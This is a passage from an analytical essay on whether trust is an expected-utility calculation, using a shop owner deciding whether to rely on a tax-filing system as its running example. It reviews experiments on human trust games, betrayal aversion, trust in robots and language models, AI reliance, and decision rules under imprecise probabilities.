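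In their 2025 chapter *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue that people trust strangers largely because they think they ought to. In two earlier studies with the $5 game or a similar one, people estimated the chance that a partner would return money at 45% on average in one study and 59% in the other. They said they would need a 62% and 75% chance of winning, respectively, to risk the same money on a lottery. Based on those answers, only 30% of them should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did.

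In the two studies, 79% and 90% of partners returned the money. Even at 79%, giving away $5 brings back $7.90 on average. People underestimated how likely their partners were to return the money but gave it to them anyway, and so earned more than they would have by applying the expected-utility rule to their own estimates.

Dunning and colleagues also changed the description of a game while keeping its payoffs. In one version, a trustor moved first and a partner responded. In the other, based on the prisoner's dilemma, two players chose at the same time between options with neutral names. In a study of 121 students, 63% trusted in the first version and 31% made the equivalent choice in the second. In a study of 97 students, the figures were 56% and 36%. Students were slightly more optimistic about their partners in the trust version, but this explained only some of the difference. When the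 researchers explained afterwards that the two games were nearly the same, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

The best evidence that people trusted out of politeness is an experiment in which some partners had to toss a coin instead of deciding for themselves. Although this slightly improved the trustor's odds, the share who trusted fell from 67% to 44%. People said that keeping the $5 was less rude when a coin would decide, since refusing a coin toss doesn't imply a judgment of anyone's character.

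The researchers also measured how much more tense and guilty people expected to feel about refusing than about trusting. This difference explained 13% of the variation in whether they trusted, more than the 9% explained by the model's own variable, the expected chance of getting money back. Pleasant feelings about giving explained 6%, and tolerance for risk 0.3%. Together these figures come to less than 30%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

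Also, the stakes in these games were about $5. When the researchers asked people why they had trusted a partner they expected to cheat them, the most common answer was "It's only $5." That can't be the whole reason, since some of the same people had refused to risk $5 on a lottery. Still, these results are weak evidence that our shop owner would risk a penalty of 3,000 to avoid offending a bookkeeper.

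### Guilt and betrayal as payoffs

A defender of the model can reply that these experimenters counted only the money, while utility also covers guilt and resentment. Suppose refusing a partner brings guilt worth g, and being cheated brings a further loss worth b. With x for the payoff from honoured trust, y for keeping the money and z for abused trust, the threshold becomes

(y − g − z + b) / (x − z + b)

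In the $5 game, x is 10, y is 5 and z is 0, so the plain threshold is 0.50. Guilt worth $1 lowers it to 0.40, while a betrayal cost of $2 on its own raises it to about 0.58. Someone with both has a threshold of 0.50 again, and so behaves the same as someone who feels neither.

This makes the model fit the results too easily. If people trust more than the money warrants, a researcher can say they feel guilty about refusing, and if they trust less, that they fear betrayal. Suitable values of g and b can produce any threshold between 0 and 1. If a researcher estimates those values from people's choices, using them to explain the same choices is not a prediction.

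The extra terms become useful when something else determines their size, as in the coin experiment. Taking the decision away from the partner should remove both the guilt of refusing him and the pain of being cheated by him. Losing the guilt should make people trust less, and losing the pain should make them trust more. They trusted less, so guilt seems to have been the stronger influence in that game. Dunning and colleagues also report that people expected to feel betrayed if a partner kept the money, but that the strength of this feeling was unrelated to whether they trusted. This makes it harder to justify applying the betrayal cost to every trust game.

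Larger stakes would provide another test. If all the payoffs in the $5 game were a hundred times larger and refusing still brought guilt worth $1, the threshold would be 499/1,000, almost the same as the 0.50 threshold of someone who felt no guilt. So if people weigh guilt against money, and guilt stays about the same size, they should act more like someone who feels no guilt as the sums grow. They should trust about as often as before if they are instead following a rule against insulting a partner. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart if she specified beforehand how much guilt should grow with the money.

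Dunning and colleagues describe trust as an obligation rather than a preference. In one of their studies, 41% of the people who trusted said they didn't want to or had mixed feelings about it, while only 18% said they shouldn't or had mixed feelings about whether they should. One can still assign a higher utility to what these people did, but that number then mainly reflects their choice and is a poor guide to what they thought was good for them.

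### Safety products and robots

If the simple model fails because of guilt and betrayal, it should work better when the trustee is a machine. The shop owner can't hurt a tax system's feelings by doing her own return, and the system doesn't keep money for itself when it fails her. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite a result that fits this. Daniel Houser and others found that people's attitudes to risk were related to how much they invested when a computer decided the return, but not when a person did.

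People can feel betrayed by objects, though. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) examines products that sometimes cause the harm they are meant to prevent, such as a vaccine that causes disease or an air bag that inflates with enough force to kill someone. It reports that consumers tend to choose products that protect them less well overall to avoid a very small chance of this kind of harm.

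For example, suppose that out of 10,000 drivers in serious crashes, 300 would die from the crash with one air bag. With another, 195 would die from the crash and five from the air bag. Someone who picks the first air bag accepts 105 more deaths from crashes to avoid five from the air bag. For her choice to have the higher expected utility, being killed by an air bag would have to be more than 21 times as bad as being killed by a crash.

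In five studies, Gershoff and Koehler found that people became more willing to choose the safer product when something dampened their emotional response. This happened when the product did harm by failing to act rather than by acting, when people saw positive images or a picture of the risks, and when they were choosing for someone else. The dislike of betrayal was also weaker in people with an intuitive style of thinking. This suggests that much of the aversion comes from a momentary feeling, which an expected-utility calculation could include only by changing the payoffs with conditions such as whether people saw a picture of the risks. Koehler and Gershoff nevertheless defended the aversion itself in an earlier commentary, *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005).

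*Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) compares trust in people with trust in machines, using a trust game with 387 participants. Each investor had $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee could return some of it. The trustee was a person, a robot, or a robot that passed whatever it kept to another participant. The "robot" was a program that picked its response at random from those that people had given to the same investment, so an investor faced the same odds whether the trustee was human or not.

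| Trustee | Investors | Average investment | Invested nothing | Invested everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 85 | $6.01 | 13% | 32% |
| Robot | 71 | $6.11 | 7% | 24% |
| Robot acting for a person | 73 | $6.18 | 5% | 19% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though with groups this size the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about a dollar in the average investment. Investors in every group ended up with about $10 on average, so they took a risk for almost no extra money.

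Investors' feelings afterwards were less alike. Those who had sent little felt guiltier if a person stood to gain from the investment, but guilt was unrelated to the amount sent when the robot acted for nobody. A poor return also made people angrier at a human trustee than at a robot.

Investors sent neither less nor more to the robot that acted for nobody, though they should have sent it less if guilt were the main reason for trusting, and more if fear of betrayal were holding them back. Guilt and fear may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have had much effect on the amount sent. Investors could also avoid an outright refusal by sending $4 or $6, which, as Fetchenhauer and Dunning point out, spares people the painful choice between complete trust and none.

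Wu, Linder and colleagues (2016) had people play a game in which they entrusted coins to another player over several rounds. They cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but came to trust robots more completely. Repeated play may therefore reveal a difference that a single investment doesn't.

### Language models as trustors

Many of the newest trust-game experiments use language models as players. *Social Priors* (2026) tested how descriptions of AI users affect a model's behaviour. The researchers gave some models prosocial training and others antisocial training, then had each decide how much of $10 to send to another player. After the models saw a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, those with antisocial training sent $7.30 to someone described simply as a person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. Those with prosocial training sent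 about $8.60 to each.

Both players had equally good records, so a trustor who learned only from those records should have sent them the same amount. The difference could still fit the expected-utility model if antisocial training had taught the models to expect less from AI users. The results for OLMo, an open language model, are harder to explain this way. It sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. But when the researchers asked in a separate query how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10, the antisocially trained version gave the higher figure, $13.20 compared with $12.60. A model's stated expectation may have little to do with how it chooses, and the same could be true of people who fill in questionnaires about trust.

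Some researchers hope to use models in place of human participants. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats delegating to an AI agent as the kind of risk people take in a trust game, and explores whether the model with the most human-like expectations can stand in for a large number of people. But a model that matches people in one game may not do so in another. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that people typically send about half their money. According to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), models imitated how people begin a single game. In repeated games, only Claude in its default mode did so, sending over 60%, and models repaid trust significantly differently from people. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how machines trust than about whether people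 would trust machines.

### Stakes and alternatives

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change Coleman's threshold, so a good test of his rule has to change the loss relative to the gain rather than just raise the stakes. In the experiments by Snijders and Keren, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe them, whether people trusted depended strongly on where the outside option lay between the worst and best payoffs, and on the trustee's temptation, meaning how much he could gain by abusing their trust. The model predicts both effects, since the outside option's position sets the threshold and the trustee's temptation gives the trustor a clue about p.

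The evidence on automated aids is more mixed. Higher stakes made people more careful in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and in online experiments by Wagner and colleagues, but in the smoke-filled building nearly everyone still followed a robot they had seen fail. People's choices moved in the expected direction when the experimenter spelled out the stakes, but calculating is also easiest under those conditions.

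The outside option may explain a finding in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) that otherwise looks like a quirk of psychology. The study asked 55 students in Colombia whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, someone their own age, an adult or a priest. Adults received 35% of the choices and AI 28%. In a group of nine situations that included questions of fact, AI received about 74%.

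Students with less trust in people were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust" and suggest that distrust of people redirects trust to machines. Expected utility can explain the result without any change in the students' opinion of AI. If the shop owner decided that all accountants were crooks, she would lose her best alternative to the tax system, and her threshold would fall from about 0.93 back to 0.90. She would then start using the system, which is right 92% of the time.

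The students also had to choose one of the five guides, so anyone who rejected the human guides could only choose a machine. To show that trust had moved from people to machines, the researchers would need to lower someone's opinion of people and see whether her opinion of the AI rose.

The link is also uncertain. The researchers trained a program to predict whether students would choose AI, based on their background and earlier trust. In the three situations tested, it scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished students who chose AI from those who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its average precision reached 0.88, but even random guesses score high on that measure when most people choose AI.

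### Relying on advice at the wrong times

Someone can trust a machine about as often as she should and still do worse than she could, because she trusts it on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. They use this comparison to distinguish trusting the machine on the wrong occasions from trusting it too often or too rarely.

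Researchers usually say that people rely on AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition counts bad luck as bad judgment. If the AI is right 90% of the time in cases of a certain kind and a person has no better information, she should accept its advice in all of them, including those where it turns out to be wrong. The usual definition can also lead to contradictions. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet researchers often find that most of their errors came from accepting its wrong answers.

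Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her own first answer. Suppose the shop owner and her tax system disagree about 100 receipts, and one of them is correct on each. Sixty of the receipts are for stock, and the system is correct on 80% of them. The other 40 are for travel, and the system is correct on only 30% of them.

She would get 48 + 12 = 60 receipts right by always following the system and 40 by always keeping her own answer. The higher score, 60, is the *rational baseline*. If she knew the system's strengths, she would follow it on stock and ignore it on travel, and get 48 + 28 = 76 right, which is the *rational benchmark*. Combining her answers with the system's could therefore add at most 16 correct receipts to the baseline.

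Suppose the shop owner follows the system on 70 of the 100 receipts but cannot tell when it is reliable, so she follows it on 70% of each kind of receipt. She gets 54 right on average, which is 22 fewer than the benchmark and fewer than if she had always followed the system.

To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result anyone could get while following the system equally often. With 70 acceptances, the best choice is to follow it on all 60 receipts for stock and ten of those for travel, which gives 48 + 3 + 21 = 72. The drop from 76 to 72 is the *reliance loss*, due to following the system too often. The drop from 72 to 54 is the *discrimination loss*, due to failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 16 that combining could add, to compare experiments with different payoffs.

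A warning to trust the system less wouldn't help her. If she cut her acceptances to 60 but still spread them evenly over both kinds of receipt, her level of reliance would be ideal, but she would get only 52 right. The system is better than she is on average, so she does worse if she follows it less often without knowing which receipts to judge herself.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as good as they were. With this help, people did better than they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it slightly too much, but nearly all of the gap between their results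 and the benchmark was discrimination loss. Explanations might therefore do more good if they showed when the AI is likely to be wrong than if they were used to raise or lower people's trust in general.

In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained very little from also considering the human's opinion, so the experiment can hardly show whether people and machines do better together. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting parts of the review, but the reliance loss was about the same.

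The benchmark is easier to calculate for receipts of two kinds than for legal puzzles or hotel reviews, because every puzzle and review is different. For the puzzles and reviews, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's results in their main analysis as if they were known in advance. This gives the imaginary decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which makes the benchmark too high and can make people look worse at telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

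## When the numbers cannot be fixed

Many people don't weigh expected utilities when they decide whether to trust, but they might do better if they did. However, the expected-utility rule is only useful to someone who can supply the numbers. The shop owner example has so far assumed that the system gets 95% of returns right, with a gain of 400 and a loss of 3,600. In real life she would have to find or guess these figures.

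### Right on average, wrong on this return

Suppose the tax system is right on 99% of ordinary returns but only 59% of unusual ones, such as those of people who moved premises during the year. If nine returns in ten are ordinary, the system's overall reliability is still 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59, or 95%. On average, the shop owner gains 360 by letting the system file an ordinary return instead of doing the work herself, and loses 1,240 by letting it file an unusual one.

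If she doesn't know which kind of return she has, 0.95 is the right probability to use, and trusting gains her 200 on average. But if something about her business makes her return unusual every year, she can expect to lose 1,240 a year by trusting, even though the statistic is accurate.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies users in this position. An AI system is "jagged" if it does well on one task and badly on another that looks much the same. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers only at randomly scattered points. Elsewhere, it estimates the answer from the nearest known point on each side, so its error tends to be largest in the middle of a wide gap. Users know how good the AI is overall, but can't see where the known points are.

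Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag more on longer spans. If the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If she needs spans under 6 metres to be safe, she would be wrong to feel reassured by the 5-metre average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

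When points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected squared error is also twice what you would calculate from the average gap. Adding points makes the AI better everywhere but no less jagged. If the engineer doubled the number of pylons, the spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the long ones.

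The doubling misleads people only if whoever measures the AI gives every gap equal weight. A company that tested its tax system on a random sample of its customers' returns would weight each kind of return correctly, and its 95% figure would need no correction. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, whereas developers probably collect more data on the tasks people bring most often. The model is purely theoretical, so it can't show how large the effect is in practice. The simpler point that a correct average can be a poor guide to one return doesn't depend on the model.

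The best reply is that the expected-utility rule calls for the probability of success given what the trustor knows about her own case, not an average over everybody's returns. Gans shows how much this knowledge can be worth by imagining a user who sees the AI's expected error on each task and uses the AI only where that error is small enough. This user always gains something, even from an AI that isn't good enough to use on every task. If using the AI on every task would be barely worthwhile, Gans's formula implies that choosing the right tasks gains her about a third of what she would gain from a perfect AI.

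The same is true of tax returns. If half of all returns were unusual, the system would be right only 79% of the time, and a shop owner who couldn't tell the two kinds apart should refuse it. An owner who could tell them apart should use it for ordinary returns, and would gain 180 a year on average.

Even an unreliable warning helps. If, in the earlier case where one return in ten is unusual, the system flags 80% of unusual returns but also 10% of ordinary ones, it is right on about 98% of the returns it doesn't flag and 80% of those it does. The shop owner should let it file the unflagged returns and do the flagged ones herself, which gains her about 267 on average. She would gain 200 without the warning and 324 with a perfect one.

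The system's own confidence statements are a doubtful source for this warning if its maker earns a fee whenever she uses it. She could learn from experience, but Gans argues that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, and she files only one return a year. If she can't find out what kind of return she has, she can still check the system's work. With the check described earlier, which costs her 60 and catches 80% of errors, she would gain 284 on average, more than she gets from the imperfect warning alone.

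### A range instead of a probability

The shop owner may not even know the average. Perhaps one review puts the system's reliability at 85% and another puts it at 98%. If she has no reason to prefer either, the expected value of letting it file could be anywhere from 200 below to 320 above that of doing the work herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes how to represent such a belief as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Utilities can be just as vague. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich gives the example of a college graduate who is considering medical school but can't say precisely how likely she is to succeed there or how much she would like being a doctor.

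A vague number doesn't always matter. If the shop owner's loss from a faulty return were somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000, her trust threshold would be between 0.88 and 0.93, and she could use a system that is right 95% of the time without working out the loss more precisely. Vagueness matters when the range includes the threshold, as 0.85 to 0.98 does.

One solution is to average over the range. If she treats every reliability between 0.85 and 0.98 as equally likely, the average is 0.915 and she gains 60 by letting the system file. But the average depends on how she describes the range. A reliability of 0.85 means one faulty return in about 7, and 0.98 means one in 50. If she instead treats every number between 7 and 50 as equally likely, the average reliability is about 0.95 and she gains over 200. If doing her own return were worth 700 instead of 600, she should refuse the system under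 the first description and accept it under the second, even though she knows the same things in both cases.

Alternatively, she could assume the lowest reliability in the range. At 0.85, trusting the system would bring an expected loss of 200, so she does the return herself. She doesn't have to invent any probabilities this way, but she considers only the bottom of the range. She would refuse a system whose reliability lay between 0.89 and 0.999, although trusting it would risk an expected loss of 40 for a possible expected gain of 396. Under this rule, a trustor who knew nothing about new trustees would never try one.

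She could also decline to rank the two options. Under *maximality*, she may choose any option unless another has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. Here she may trust the system or refuse it. A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it is best at some probability in the range.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares these rules and others, including one based only on the best case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that worst-case choice, maximality and E-admissibility agree with expected utility when the set contains just one probability. All three rules also reject an option if another is better at every probability in the set.

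Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the shop owner could give the system half of her return, for half the possible gain and half the possible loss, but splitting up her records would cost her 20. E-admissibility rules this option out because it is never the best choice. Giving the system the whole return is better if the system is reliable enough to be worth using, and giving it nothing is better otherwise. Maximality permits the option because it is better than full delegation at 0.85 and better than doing everything herself at 0.98, so neither alternative is better across the whole range.

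A trustor who doesn't rank her options can end up worse off through a series of permitted choices. Suppose the system charges 40 in advance. The shop owner may pay, since she could still gain up to 280 by using it. She may then change her mind and do the return herself, since she could still lose 200 by trusting the system. She is then 40 worse off than if she had done the return herself from the start. A defender of these rules could answer that she should remember what she has already paid and plan both steps together, but the rules as stated don't require this.

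For the tax return, looking for an option that does well across the whole range is better than any of these. The table compares each option with her doing the work herself.

| Option | Reliability 0.85 | Reliability 0.915 | Reliability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate unchecked | −200 | +60 | +320 |
| Delegate and check | +172 | +245 | +318 |

Checking the system's work is better than doing the return herself at every reliability in the range, so she would not do it herself under any rule that compares the options across the whole range. Delegating without a check is best only at the very top of the range, and then by about 2. Checking is the best option under both averaging and worst-case choice. Trustors won't always have such a good compromise, especially when a mistake is hard to spot, but it makes sense to look for one before arguing about which rule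 to use.

### What a refusal reveals

However the shop owner handles a range, she either lets the system file or she doesn't. That choice alone doesn't show an observer how reliable she thinks the system is. If she refuses, she may think it is right only 85% of the time, which is below her threshold of 0.90 for a loss of 3,600. Or she may believe the 95% figure but have more to lose. If a faulty return would cost her 10,000, say because her bank would call in a loan, her threshold is about 0.96 and she should still refuse.

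Her choice shows only that the odds of success, as she sees them, are lower than the ratio of her loss to her gain. If she believes the 95% figure, she puts the odds at 19 to 1, so with a gain of 400, any loss above 7,600 would explain her refusal.

The best way to help her depends on why she refuses the system. If she underrates it, its maker could show her its record, but that won't change her mind if she is afraid of losing her loan. In that case, a promise to cover part of the damage might. A company that assumed everyone who refused was ignorant of the record would keep sending evidence to people who already believed it.

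The company could tell these customers apart by changing the loss without changing the system. If it capped the loss at 3,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.88. The customer who thinks the system is 95% likely to be right would accept, while the one who thinks it is 85% likely would still refuse. The company could also offer each of them a small bet on a stranger's return, which wins 100 if the system gets the return right and loses 900 if it doesn't. On average, the bet gains 50 at 95% and loses 50 at 85%. Because neither woman's own loan is at stake, her answer depends mainly on how likely she thinks the system is to be right.

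The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains the general mathematical reply to this difficulty. If a person's preferences among all possible gambles obey certain axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities for her, as well as her utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. So choices can reveal beliefs and utilities separately, but only if there are enough choices and they are consistent. One refusal of a tax system is far too little evidence, and real people's choices are often inconsistent.

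The difficulty is also worse for observers than for the trustor, who can ask herself what she believes and fears. Looking inward can tell her what her utilities are if utility measures something real, such as how strongly she desires an outcome. But some philosophers hold that a person's utilities only summarize her preferences. On that view, she can't consult her utilities to find out what to prefer, and the advice to maximize expected utility amounts to making this choice consistent with her others.

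In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) met a related problem when they tried to measure trust from how people use an AI's answers. In their model, a worker has some evidence about a yes-or-no question and receives more from an AI. She adds the two together, but first multiplies the AI's evidence by a number that represents her trust. If the number is 1, she takes the AI's evidence at face value, and if it is below 1, she discounts that evidence.

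Kong and colleagues show that, in their model, a worker's belief that the AI isn't very capable would not affect what she does, so a low number can't be read as a sign of that belief. Suppose the AI reports a 90% chance that the answer is yes, and she thinks its reports are *calibrated*, meaning that it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. If she also thinks the AI is weak, she will expect it to be this sure only rarely. But when it does report 90%, she should give that report the same weight as one from a strong system.

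Kong and colleagues therefore treat trust as a discount that the worker applies after forming her beliefs, and that no belief causes. This seems to go a little too far, because they also describe someone with low trust as acting as though the AI's reports were too extreme, and a person could well believe that they are. Their argument rules out beliefs about the AI's capability as the cause of the discount, but not doubts about its calibration, so the discount, like the shop owner's refusal, is consistent with more than one state of mind.

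Kong and colleagues do have a way to separate trust from another cause of bad decisions, which is counting the same evidence twice. They compare how the same population of workers uses two AIs whose evidence overlaps with the workers' own by different amounts. If a worker and an AI both rely on the same textbook argument, the AI's answer adds little to what she already knows. A worker who allows for this will give less weight to the AI with more overlap, while one who ignores it will treat both AIs alike.

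They applied this to an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Their sample had 2,199 answers from 315 workers. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help, but gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it deserved. At that weight, someone who hears "90%" treats it as about 65%.

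A second way of estimating trust gave a similar figure, 0.25. The estimates of how well workers allowed for overlap were much less stable. On a scale from 0 (ignoring overlap) to 1 (fully allowing for it), one method gave 0.32 and the other gave 1. Each worker also used only one of the AIs, so the comparison relies on the two groups being similar. The design could measure the discount fairly well, but it provided little information about how workers allowed for overlap.

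In a simulation, Kong and colleagues replaced the workers' final choices with those of a program that weighed their stated confidence against the AI's usual accuracy on each question. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the program couldn't. People who seem to trust an AI too little may partly be acting on information that the observer doesn't have.

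### Harms that no odds excuse

In all these cases, a higher probability of success can make up for a larger loss. But Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a trustor may find some possible damage too great to risk, however unlikely it is and however much she might gain. Their model therefore includes an "acceptable damage" threshold, and they recommend something like it for artificial decision-makers as well as people.

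Suppose the shop owner will accept any loss up to 5,000 and nothing above it. If the possible loss is 4,999, she follows the ordinary rule and lets a system file returns if it is right more than about 93% of the time, but if the loss is 5,001, she refuses every system that could fail, even one that fails once in a billion returns.

No finite loss can have this effect under Coleman's rule. If a faulty return would ruin her, leaving her at −100,000, her loss is 100,600 and her threshold is about 0.996. A system that ruined one customer in 10,000 and otherwise did the job well would still be worth 390 more to her than doing the return herself.

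The damage limit breaks *continuity*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Continuity holds that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. A trustor with a damage limit won't accept any such gamble if the worst outcome is bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that continuity also fails if an outcome has infinite disutility, which is another way of saying that nothing could compensate for it.

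The obvious objection is that people accept small chances of disaster every day. Someone who drives across town to save a little on groceries takes a tiny risk of being killed. If death counts as unacceptable damage at any odds, she should never get into a car, and staying at home isn't perfectly safe either. The shop owner who refuses the tax system to avoid ruin might also ruin herself with her own bookkeeping, or have an accident on the way to an accountant. If every option carries some chance of unacceptable damage, the limit excludes them all and doesn't help her choose.

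Infinite disutility has the same problem, since a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 50% chance. A trustor could avoid this by ranking her aims, so that she first minimises the chance of disaster and considers money only to break ties. But she would then have to give up any amount of money to make a remote danger slightly less likely.

A more promising repair is to ignore very small probabilities, as some philosophers recommend. The shop owner might apply her damage limit only when the chance of ruin is above one in 100,000. She could then drive to the shops, but her limit would depend on probability, and Castelfranchi and Falcone intended it not to. She would also have to decide which risks to count together. If she ignores a one in 200,000 chance of ruin every day, she accepts a nearly 2% chance over ten years. A company that ignored the same chance on each of a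 million returns could expect to ruin five customers.

The limit is easier to defend as a rule for people who can't estimate small probabilities. To decide by expected utility, the shop owner needs to know whether ruin happens more or less often than about once in 250 returns. She would have to see about 750 returns in a row without a disaster to be 95% confident that it happens less often. Most trustors have far less evidence than this, and a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten could ruin them. Refusing all such risks, apart from those that people run every day anyway, would lose them some good opportunities but protect them from their own bad guesses. The reason for this policy is that it probably leads to better results, so someone who adopts it is still weighing gains against losses, but in advance and for a whole class of decisions at once.

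### Problems that nobody has defined

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) call choosing a policy in advance a second-order decision, a term they take from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A first-order decision is the choice itself, while a second-order decision is about how to make that choice, for example by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to someone else. Trusting an AI is a form of delegating, so it is only one of several ways to deal with uncertainty. Benk and Sokol complain that researchers usually ask whether people trust the AI to the right degree and rarely ask whether delegating was a sensible way to decide.

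They describe a hiker who comes to a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly reports, that path is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The tool was right about the distance and he trusted it, but knowing this is little help in judging whether he decided well. He could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called a more experienced hiker.

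Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust is useful only for what decision theorists call *small-world* problems, in which people can list the possible situations and their consequences, and can find out any probabilities they don't know. In *large-world* problems, people don't know everything that might happen and may not be sure what they want. Benk and Sokol report that Leonard Savage, whose axioms are among the foundations of expected utility, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such problems.

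They argue that calibration requires a way to tell whether the AI's output was correct, a fixed standard, and a settled list of options and aims. Advice about a career or medical treatment may lack all of these. The AI may even change what the user wants while advising her, and so change the standard she would use to judge its advice. They make the same objection to the framework of Guo and colleagues, which has to assume that utilities are known.

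The hiker is not the best example for their case. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool fulfilled its contract, which was to find the shorter path, and the hiker's mistake was to trust it to find a safe one. An expected-utility comparison could easily include the outcome of being caught in the open by a storm, but the hiker would have to think of the storm first, and the theory doesn't specify which outcomes to include. Benk and Sokol cite Gideon Keren and Wändi Bruine de Bruin's view that once someone has set out the structure of a problem, making the decision is almost trivial.

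Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment showing that people decide better when an AI helps them work out their aims and options. They also admit that it is hard to judge a decision by how someone made it, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after his injury, however carefully he thought about it.

Filing a tax return is close to a small-world problem. The tax office decides what counts as correct, the penalties are public, and other people's returns provide evidence about the system. Suppose the shop owner asked the same system whether to sell the shop. She might not know what she would do with her days afterwards, or whether she would miss the customers. She could not learn from past returns how often the system is right about a decision like this.

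## Whether trust is a calculation at all

The expected-utility rule can be good advice about when to rely on someone, and can predict fairly well what people do, without explaining what trust is. If trust is just the willingness to take a good bet, the shop owner trusts the tax system as soon as she thinks its chance of success is above her threshold of 0.90 and is willing to act on that.

Nickel and Vaesen divide theories of trust into three families. The first, which they trace to Thomas Hobbes, treats trust as a bet of this kind. In the second, trust replaces risk assessment, so people rely on someone out of habit, loyalty or optimism without considering the odds. The third treats trust as a moral attitude, in which the trustor holds the other person responsible for doing what they are trusted to do.

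### What risk assessment does to trust

Nickel and Vaesen compare the three families by imagining a client who hires a company to dredge a harbour. She could study the company's methods and its whole history, insure herself against its mistakes, and plan to monitor every stage of the work. Or she could count on the company to know its business and obey the rules. It seems natural to say that she trusts the company in the second case, but that in the first she either doesn't fully trust it or no longer needs to. On the betting view, though, the first case gives her the best possible grounds for trust, because she has made failure both less likely and less costly.

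The betting view can explain the insurance. A policy that paid most of the penalty for a faulty return would lower the shop owner's threshold for relying on the system without changing her opinion of it. She would *need* less trust than before, as people ordinarily say of someone with good insurance.

The investigation is harder to explain on the betting view, because it raises p and so should increase trust. People do say that someone's record led them to trust him, but it sounds wrong to say that a client trusts a company completely while she is still investigating it. The moral view fits this better. As Nickel and Vaesen describe it, people may examine someone closely before they trust him, but then they largely stop, and continued surveillance is a sign that trust is missing.

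The betting view better explains why trust is harder to justify when more is at stake. The organiser of the secret protest group could go to prison, so she needs better evidence about a new member than a chess club would. Coleman's threshold captures this directly. The moral view explains it only in part, because danger may make strangers less dependable but bring out the loyalty of close friends.

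The betting view can explain why trust is more likely to develop through riskier exchanges, a finding that seems at first to count against it. Nickel and Vaesen describe work by Linda Molm and colleagues, who found that trust was more likely to develop between people who did each other favours without any guarantee of a return than between people who traded under binding agreements. A calculating trustor would react in the same way. Suppose the shop owner thinks that half of all bookkeepers are honest, and that the selfish ones work carefully 40% of the time when nothing forces them to. One careful job then raises the chance that her bookkeeper is honest from 50% to 71%. If a contract had forced every bookkeeper to be careful, she would have learned nothing about his honesty.

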